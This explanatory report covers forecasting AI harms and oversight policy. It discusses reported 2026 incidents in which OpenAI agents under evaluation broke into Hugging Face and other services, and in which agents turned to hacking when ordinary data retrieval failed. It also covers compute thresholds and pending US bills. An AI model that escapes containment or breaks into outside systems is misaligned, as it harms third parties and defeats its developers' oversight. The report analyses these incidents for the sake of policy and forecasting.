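The Jeffreys prior is a common choice when a forecaster has little other information. Its advantage is that it gives the same answer whether the forecaster expresses the unknown as events per year or as years between events. For a Poisson process with a yearly rate of λ, it weights each rate in proportion to 1/√λ.

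The probability of exactly one event in a year is λe^(−λ). Multiplying this by the prior gives each rate a new weight proportional to √λ e^(−λ). The chance of no event in the next year at a given rate is e^(−λ), so the forecaster averages that quantity using the new weights:

P(no event) = ∫ e^(−λ) √λ e^(−λ) dλ ÷ ∫ √λ e^(−λ) dλ = 0.5^1.5 ≈ 0.35

Both integrals run from zero to infinity, and the chance of at least one more event comes to 1 − 0.5^1.5, or about 65%. A prior that weights every rate equally would give 75%, and one proportional to 1/λ would give 50%.

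The estimate also depends on the period chosen. If the forecaster counted one event in three years, the estimated chance of another in the next year would fall to 35%. But developers ran far fewer capable agents in 2024 than in 2026, so weighting the two years equally would understate the risk.

**Adjusting the rate.** If the forecaster has counted n events in the past year and expects next year's rate to be m times as high, the formula becomes

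P(at least one) = 1 − (1/(1 + m))^(n + 0.5)

| Events counted in the past year | Rate halves | Rate unchanged | Rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the Hugging Face breach | 46% | 65% | 81% |
| 3: one for each developer that disclosed hacks | 76% | 91% | 98% |
| 6: each known victim of the agents that attacked Hugging Face | 93% | 99% | Over 99% |

The last row counts Hugging Face, the Modal customer and the four other services whose accounts the agents entered, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026) also describes. This count is a poor basis for a forecast because the same agents caused all six break-ins, making them one outbreak rather than six independent events. Counting victims separately makes sense for estimating how many organizations the next outbreak might affect, but it exaggerates the evidence that there will be another.

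Counting by developer is better, since each company runs its own models. There are then three events, one each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* reports that Meta's happened during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular. If the Meta model was already available to the public, its event would not count under the rules above. That would leave two events, and the chance would be 82% if the rate stayed the same.

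The true count is probably higher. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* adds that this figure covers only notices sent by September 26, and that OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data.

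OpenAI's criteria for notifying a third party include possibly getting past security controls, making an online service less available, and otherwise harming a website, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), so a notice does not necessarily mean that agents broke in. Some agents only posted unwanted material, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". The review concerns agents in training and evaluation, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), so many of the models were probably contained, although developers also evaluate models that are already on sale.

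**Use, spread and safeguards.** Growing use and the spread of abilities will both push up the rate of serious incidents. Perhaps only a few companies had a model capable of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. If other developers catch up as quickly as the estimates of capability lag suggest, several more will be testing such models before December 2027, and each will have to contain them.

Safeguards should lower the rate. OpenAI announced stricter controls on August 18, and Anthropic has cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet for now. However, Nolan reports that Transluce found some evidence of similar OpenAI agent activity until at least September 16, including failed attempts to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. If Transluce identified the agents correctly, OpenAI's new controls had not stopped the activity after about a month.

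Transluce also found that the agents it studied were doing ordinary data retrieval and turned to hacking when public webpages did not have the data they needed. A developer that adds safeguards only to its hacking tests would therefore leave much of the risk in place, and a reference class of only hacking tests would be too narrow.

A probability of about 90% seems reasonable for the question as written. Three developers have already disclosed hacks, and OpenAI's notices suggest the real number of compromises is well above three. The main reasons for doubt are that controls have tightened since July and that someone has to confirm publicly that a contained model was responsible.

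An event as serious as the Hugging Face breach is less likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found. If the question required a contained model to gain full control of another company's production server, one event in one year would be a fair count. Stronger safeguards lower the 65%, but more developers with capable models raise it again, so about 50% is a defensible forecast. It is much less certain than the 90% because it rests on a single event and a guess about how far those two changes offset each other.

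*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying forecast revisions to concrete, observable triggers. One trigger here would be the end of OpenAI's review, if the company says how many of the notified organizations were actually broken into. Another would be an outside audit confirming that the leading developers run their riskiest tests on physically disconnected computers, which should lower both forecasts sharply. Six months without another serious breach would also be evidence. If nothing else changed in that time, the formula would give a 35% chance for the remaining six months.

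### Fraud: forecasting a total

Fraud with AI is so common that more cases are certain, and the useful forecast is how many. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025. The 2026 count is very unlikely to fall below 10,000, a drop of 55%, while the tools are getting cheaper and better. The main uncertainty is how victims and the FBI will apply the AI-related category, which is only a year old.

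There is a longer record for online crime as a whole. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% growth a year. LEAP asked experts how the total would change under slow and rapid AI progress:

| Year | Past growth continues | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $27 billion | $25 billion | $31 billion |
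| 2031 | $87 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The median expert therefore expects growth to slow by 2031 even if AI progresses rapidly. That may be right, since banks and platforms can adapt. But experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more if progress is rapid, so a continuation of the past trend is well within their forecast range.

These forecasts don't cover which models criminals will use. Weaker models will plausibly account for most AI fraud, because convincing fakes no longer require the best model, but nobody could test that prediction with the FBI's data. A forecaster could instead take a fixed sample of court cases and predict how many will identify the model used, and what kind of model it will be.

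### Mass-casualty events: forecasting without a base rate

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center define a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained the definition to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. These thresholds match those in some frontier AI laws. As of October 2026, no such attack had happened.

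The Jeffreys formula still gives an answer when the count is zero, but the answer is nearly useless because it depends only on the period the forecaster chooses. The estimated chance of an event in the next year is 29% after one year without events, 11% after four years (roughly the time since ChatGPT's launch), and 5% after ten.

Forecasters can instead estimate each part of the risk separately. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the severity of a successful attack. It rates conflict and AI as more likely to raise the success rate than to raise the rate of attempts or the severity.

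Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year try to cause mass casualties and each has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The yearly chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^10, or 4.9%. If AI doubled each group's chance, the total would rise to 9.6%. None of these inputs is known, but experts can argue about each one separately and see which one should change with new evidence about terrorists' access to laboratories or materials.

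Under US terrorism insurance law, the government makes insurers estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario specifies a car bomb containing radioactive cesium on a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the government should run the same exercise for severe AI risks.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) works out the method in detail. One group writes specific scenarios, including what causes the disaster and what might limit it. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The writers and underwriters work independently, which should stop the person who invents a vivid story from also deciding how likely it is. The process is meant to counter the "Lucretius problem", the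 tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

This method is better than assuming that an unprecedented event has zero probability. But underwriters have decades of claims to learn from when they price hurricane risk, and they would have none for an AI-assisted biological attack. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method can't remove this deep uncertainty. Its figures are most useful for comparing scenarios and finding which assumptions matter, and are much less reliable as absolute probabilities.

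### Which models would terrorists use?

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on October 15, 2026, works backward from an imagined attack to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have allowed it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either a closed frontier model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

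In both cases, the attackers would most likely use a model that was already widely deployed. The closed model would be in the frontier row and the open-weight model usually in the weaker row, so the prediction is firmer about access than about capability. An attack using an older closed model, a single-purpose program, or a closed frontier model with strong safeguards would count against the prediction.

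*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, also predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available platforms rather than develop frontier systems themselves. Terrorist groups usually have little money and few elite engineers, and a failed experiment can expose their members. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade.

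The "commercial models" in this forecast include the leading companies' flagships, so it doesn't imply that terrorists will use weaker models. Indian investigators reportedly allege that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make an explosive device. The case supports CSIS's view about access, but it doesn't establish which ChatGPT model he used or whether YouTube alone would have been enough.

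The two forecasts differ more on scale. The Belfer researchers study how AI could contribute to a major attack. CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers only modestly more competent, because it can't supply trust within a group, calm under pressure or practical experience. CSIS also considers biological weapons hard for terrorists to develop, even with good technical advice.

A modest improvement could still produce an attack above the Belfer threshold. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues in *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, that AI companies focus too heavily on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He thinks AI is more likely to help terrorists carry out deadlier conventional attacks. Attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino and 130 in Paris, and he attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and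 logistics, all of which AI could improve.

Conventional attacks have a historical base rate, so the missing number is how often AI would turn a smaller attack into one with more than 50 victims. The rules for settling the forecast also matter here, because an attack can involve AI without AI having caused its scale. This would be true if a bomber asked a chatbot a few questions whose answers were in any manual. The older-system test can help separate such attacks from those that AI made larger.

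### How far to trust the forecasters

LEAP's panel thought a wider range of events could cause serious harm. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Such errors can happen without a frontier model or a malicious user. Military systems ranked next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

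The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying this by each group's median probability that the event happens gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters, or roughly 3% to 4% a year. These figures are approximate because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median on the other. The survey closed a month before the Hugging Face breach, which may have raised some forecasts since.

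*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) cites an October Axios report that AI companies expected a major AI catastrophe much sooner, within six to 12 months. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Such an attack might not reach LEAP's $100 billion threshold, which explains part of the difference in timing. Lawson argues that American officials and experts have issued similar warnings about cyberattacks for thirty years, and that the media treat the imagined disaster as evidence that it is coming.

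That record justifies starting with a low probability. It is weaker evidence for keeping the probability low, because the earlier warnings concerned attacks that needed many skilled people, and AI agents can now do much of that work. The companies can also see unreleased models that outsiders can't, but they benefit if lawmakers think their products are powerful, so their private information isn't conclusive. Anyone will be able to check the forecast by October 2027.

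The opposite mistake is to assume that next year's models will be much like last year's. For instance, open-weight models still trailed on long attacks against whole networks in October 2026, but they may no longer do so by the end of 2027.

However, harm does not have to grow as fast as models' abilities. More than a month after GLM-5.3 was released, Lambert had found little public sign of the damage people feared. Forecasters should therefore allow for rapid change in what models can do, and consider separately whether attackers will use those abilities and whether defenses will hold.

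### Common errors

Forecasters concerned with severe harm should estimate the chance that an incident will cross a stated threshold of harm, or the size of the largest single loss. The number of incidents is easy to forecast but doesn't measure their severity. The AI Incident Database added 362 incidents for 2025, so a forecaster could safely predict more than 300 for 2027. That prediction would probably come true whether the worst incident was a fake advertisement or a power cut that killed hundreds of people.

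Another mistake is to read a trend into one event. A trend needs at least two comparable periods, so the July 2026 incident alone could not show that contained models had suddenly begun attacking outsiders. Later discoveries have also moved the starting point earlier. According to Nolan, Transluce found strong evidence of hacking attempts by OpenAI agents as early as March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. The July incident may have been the first that a victim noticed and reported.

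Forecasters also use the word "frontier" without saying what date it refers to. Suppose someone predicted in April 2026 that criminals would use "a frontier model" to build a working exploit within a year, and a gang did so with GLM-5.3 in December. The model could do what only Mythos Preview could do in April, but by December it was well behind the leading models. Whether the forecast was right would depend on which month's frontier it meant. The forecaster could avoid this ambiguity by naming a specific ability, such as building a complete browser exploit without human help, and recording the model's rank on the day of the attack as a separate question.

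## Deciding where oversight effort should go

Regulators, companies and funders have limited money and few specialists, so they must choose which harms to work on. A good rule is to put the next unit of effort where it will prevent the most expected harm. This may not be where most harm has occurred, because some large harms are hard to reduce, while effort spent on a rare but easily reduced harm can sometimes prevent more.

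Suppose, using invented figures, that AI fraud costs $2 billion a year and a new program would prevent 1% of it, saving $20 million. Suppose also that contained models have a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $50 million a year. A laboratory program that costs the same as the fraud program and halves this chance would save an expected $25 million. The laboratory program is the better use of the money, even though fraud does 40 times as much expected harm.

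Small changes to the inputs can reverse the order:

| Version of the example | Fraud program saves | Laboratory program saves |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $20 million | $25 million |
| The yearly chance of disaster is 0.4% | $20 million | $20 million |
| The yearly chance of disaster is 0.1% | $20 million | $5 million |
| The laboratory program cuts the chance by only a quarter | $20 million | $12.5 million |
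| Each program has already run once, and someone pays for a second round | $19.8 million | $12.5 million |

The fraud program is the better choice if the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.4%. Nobody has measured that chance, and it would take about 750 years without a disaster to rule out a value above 0.4% from experience.

The last row shows why the rule usually leads to a mix of programs. The first halving of the chance of disaster saves $25 million, but the second saves only half as much, so money beyond the first halving should go to reducing fraud.

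Oversight effort can't always move between widely deployed weaker models and contained frontier models. A bank's fraud investigators, for example, can't switch from checking transfers with customers to securing OpenAI's test computers. The choice is mainly open to legislatures, regulators with broad powers, charitable funders and people deciding where to work.

### Models and their surroundings

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a dangerous link or attachment. The model writes only the text, which could equally be marketing, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid helping with phishing. Similarly, most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary bioengineering.

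Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse should mainly be placed where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They still want people to probe models for dangerous abilities, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix would have to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous product.

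The essay allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It deals mainly with misuse and says its argument applies less strongly to accidents, so the Hugging Face breach is outside its main subject.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. OpenAI's results support this. Targeted training greatly improved GPT-5's responses to users in distress, while ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which are part of the surrounding system, could make models far less likely to attack outside infrastructure.

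In one of their examples from early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little cybersecurity risk beyond what existing tools already posed. That example is now outdated, because open-weight models can build complete exploits. Their method is still sound. They compare a new model with the models and other technology people already have, much as the older-system test does for a past incident.

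### Work outside the laboratories

Older industries offer another argument for spreading safety work widely. Airlines have their own safety departments, although Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. In 2011, US regulators told banks to have independent reviewers check the models they used, including models they had bought. Hospitals report faults in medical devices because the manufacturer can't see what happens to patients. Manufacturers can't foresee every setting in which their products will be used, so the organizations using them need people who can spot problems and act on them. By the same reasoning, a bank that screens loan applications with a chatbot needs staff who can test it, watch its decisions and switch it off.

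The record of everyday harm largely fits this view. The Dutch tax authority's penalties caused most of the harm in the childcare benefits scandal, and a phone call to the real finance chief might have stopped the Arup fraud. Jiao and colleagues traced most incidents involving children to decisions about deployment, design and governance. But developers made many of those decisions themselves, as when Snap put a chatbot into an app used by many teenagers, so the finding only partly supports hiring safety staff outside the companies that develop AI.

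The comparison with airlines doesn't apply to contained models, which have no outside operator. Only their developer can secure them, and often only the developer can investigate. For example, only Anthropic could search its own transcripts for break-ins. Aviation regulators also inspect aircraft factories, so the older industries are not a precedent for exempting makers from oversight.

### The case for frontier rules

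Supporters of special rules for frontier AI point out that few companies build it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Representative Scott Franklin defended an early version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, by saying it covered only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A regulator with a small technical staff can watch ten companies much more closely than it can watch every bank, school and app developer.

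The small number of frontier companies makes oversight easier only if their models are the source of the harm. American rules for these companies would not cover the makers of voice cloners or Chinese open-weight models. Open-weight models also gain frontier abilities within months, so inspectors have little time before many more models could cause the same harm.

Another argument for focusing on frontier models is that the worst harms would be irreversible. Courts can't compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack, and an open-weight model can't be recalled. Waiting for better evidence is therefore riskier than it would be if the harm could be repaired later. This is a good reason to act early on severe harms, but it doesn't single out frontier models, because the death of a teenager after months of conversation with a chatbot is also irreversible.

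Acting early can also give hospitals and utilities more time to prepare, because a delay at the frontier lengthens the adaptation buffer. METR judged that limited capability was the main protection at Anthropic, which is another reason to add controls early. But delay helps only if someone uses the time. Restrictions can also hurt defenders as well as attackers, as Hugging Face's staff found in July.

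### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the rules to companies rather than particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open how strict the rules should be.

Their main reason is that many dangers are not features of any one model. A company might guard a powerful new algorithm poorly, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might run dozens of small models together, each too small for a rule about models to cover. It might also use a model privately to trade on financial markets, where the risks depend on its staff and other software.

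Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI is more like banking than medicine because developers keep changing their systems and how they run them. A manufacturer usually can't make a pill riskier after it ships, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. But a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the bank.

The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence for this view. Rules about how a company tests and monitors its models could have addressed OpenAI's missed warnings and its poorly protected test, but rules about releasing models would not have.

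Ball and Ramakrishnan also criticize laws that regulate particular uses. Their main example is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. By their reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the website's algorithm. But they also say the bill exempted small businesses that use AI, so the example fits a larger employer better. Even so, a broad definition of a "decision" can cover a lot of harmless activity.

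Regulating large developers would not prevent most everyday harm, and the proposal does not claim it would. It does not cover single-purpose tools such as facial recognition, and it notes that identity fraud is already illegal. Character.AI and the makers of "nudify" apps probably never spent $1 billion a year on research. A threshold that high spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it also exempts some that have hurt people.

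### What training-compute thresholds catch and miss

Several laws identify frontier models by the number of computing operations used to train them. For the most common type of language model, a rough estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about the same amount of text, which took roughly 4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws. The smaller model is far below both thresholds, although criminals may not need a larger one for many kinds of fraud.

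The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. The threshold can therefore identify a contained model before anyone has access to it, regardless of the developer's release plans.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a poor guide to danger, however. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models trained with more computation than this are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics. As computing costs fall, a fixed threshold also gradually covers more models that are no longer near the frontier.

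Counting the operations is also hard, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include the computing that produced artificial training data, a failed run that the developer restarted, or learning that continues after release. States could set different rules, and developers could design models to stay just under the threshold.

In a June 2026 paper, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine improvements that come from outside the base model:

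| Source of improvement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More computing during use | The model works longer on a question or combines several attempts | A model with 4 billion parameters performed on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini |
| A better surrounding system | Developers add tools, instructions or teams of agents | Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with programming tools and found a previously unknown software flaw |
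| Restricted assets | The user adds secret data, expertise or special equipment | A government could connect a model to classified information about software flaws |

None of these raises the total training compute, so a model can become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. The paper cites research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Outsiders can also make such improvements after release, so the developer can't test for all of them in advance.

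One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do, since many of the best-known demonstrations used frontier models or models close to them. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if that limit stays where it is, more people can reach a dangerous level as easily available models improve. The 2025 espionage campaign supports both sides, because the hackers combined one of the best models on sale with elaborate software of their own. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable first filter for finding the most powerful new models, but it shouldn't be the only test of which systems need oversight.

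Goemans and colleagues would add rules for products built on models, developers as organizations, agents and cloud computing. For example, a cloud company might inspect a customer's activity if a sudden rise in computing use coincided with signs of dangerous content. Privacy law and cost are serious obstacles, and the method would miss anyone using a private computer. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility with other companies, though checks on cloud customers would also burden Google.

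Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would avoid relying on compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for these abilities if finding them brings a model under strict rules. Outside testers would weaken that incentive.

### Matching tools to harms

Most tools work better on one side of the comparison:

| Tool | Harm from widely deployed systems | Harm from contained models |
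|---|---|---|
| Product rules, such as age limits and driver monitoring | Make unsafe designs less common | Little effect |
| Fraud controls, such as calling customers back before large transfers | Stop losses whichever model made the fake | Little effect |
| Platform monitoring | Finds hackers and users in distress, but misses open-weight models on private computers | Little effect unless developers watch their internal agents as closely |
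| Pre-release tests | Find dangerous abilities and bad responses before customers do | Show how much containment a model needs, but can cause harm themselves |
| Security for internal use | Prevents thieves from spreading a model's weights | Prevents escapes and break-ins |
| Incident reporting | Shows which products and uses hurt people | Reveals events that only the developer knows about |
| Public defenses, such as faster repairs and recovery plans | Limit the damage from criminals using any model | Limit the damage from escaped agents |

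Incident reporting and public defenses address harm from both widely deployed and contained models. The network restrictions that kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's main database would also have hindered a criminal using a downloaded model. Security for internal use mainly addresses contained models, but it also protects the public if it prevents theft of a model's weights.

A program that reduces both kinds of harm can be the best choice even if a specialized program does better on each. In the invented example, suppose a third program of the same cost strengthens payment systems and computer networks, preventing 0.5% of fraud and cutting the chance of the disaster by a third. It saves $10 million on fraud and nearly $17 million on the disaster. The total of almost $27 million is more than either of the other programs saves.

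Incident reporting prevents little harm directly, but it can improve later choices. Suppose the yearly chance of the $10 billion disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. Without more information, the best choice is the laboratory program, which saves $5 million in the first case and $45 million in the second, or $25 million on average. Someone who knew the true chance would choose the fraud program in the first case and the laboratory program in the second, saving $32.5 million on average. Perfect information would therefore be worth up to $7.5 million a year. Real reports would be worth less because they would only partly reduce the uncertainty.

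Pre-release tests need particular care, because a test of hacking ability led to the Hugging Face breach. Developers should secure the test environment before they begin testing. Requiring more tests without requiring better security could increase the danger from contained models.

### Where the law puts the effort now

The EU's AI Act addresses both kinds of system. It treats uses such as credit scoring, hiring and access to essential public services as high-risk. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring has its own duties, including human oversight, monitoring and keeping logs, even if another company built the system. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

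Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the strictest cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. But it generally exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. A model that a company never intends to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, may therefore be largely exempt.

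The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concentrates on hacking. It directs agencies to strengthen government systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures are useful against attackers whatever model they use.

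The order creates a voluntary system in which developers of the strongest models can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability instead of a compute threshold. The order also rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. Because the 30 days come before a planned release, a model that its developer never releases might never receive this scrutiny.

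Outsiders can't judge how well the system works. The government completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers that don't depend on AI companies for money, and publishing the criteria for choosing partners.

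A second voluntary agreement covers companies' internal practices more directly. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House plan based on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have since agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. These commitments could address the failures behind the Hugging Face breach, but companies are not required to keep them.

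In the United States, binding rules for frontier models come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), although California's and New York's disclosure thresholds leave out many harmful events.

Congress is considering three major bills, none of which had become law by December 4, 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

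| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power over developers | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
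| Status | Revised version of a July bill | New bill | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

SAFE AI does the most about contained models. It would require testing before a company uses a model internally, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the Hugging Face breach. The testing requirement might not have prevented that breach, which happened during a test, but the threat of liability would have given OpenAI a financial reason to secure the test. Liability would be much less useful against fraud, because the model usually does what the criminal intends.

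All three bills focus on advanced models, so they would leave most everyday harm to existing authorities such as the FBI, the courts and the traffic safety agency that investigated Autopilot. That division makes sense if those authorities can already act and nobody yet oversees the laboratories. It makes less sense for companion chatbots and automated decisions about public benefits, where victims have often had to sue after the harm was done.

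The bills' prospects are uncertain. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help bills sponsored mostly by Democrats, but the president could still veto them.

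SAFE AI would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it as early as January 2027, those measures would not take effect until July 2028. If open-weight models trail frontier models by three to seven months, they would gain the abilities that only frontier models had when the law passed about a year before those measures began.
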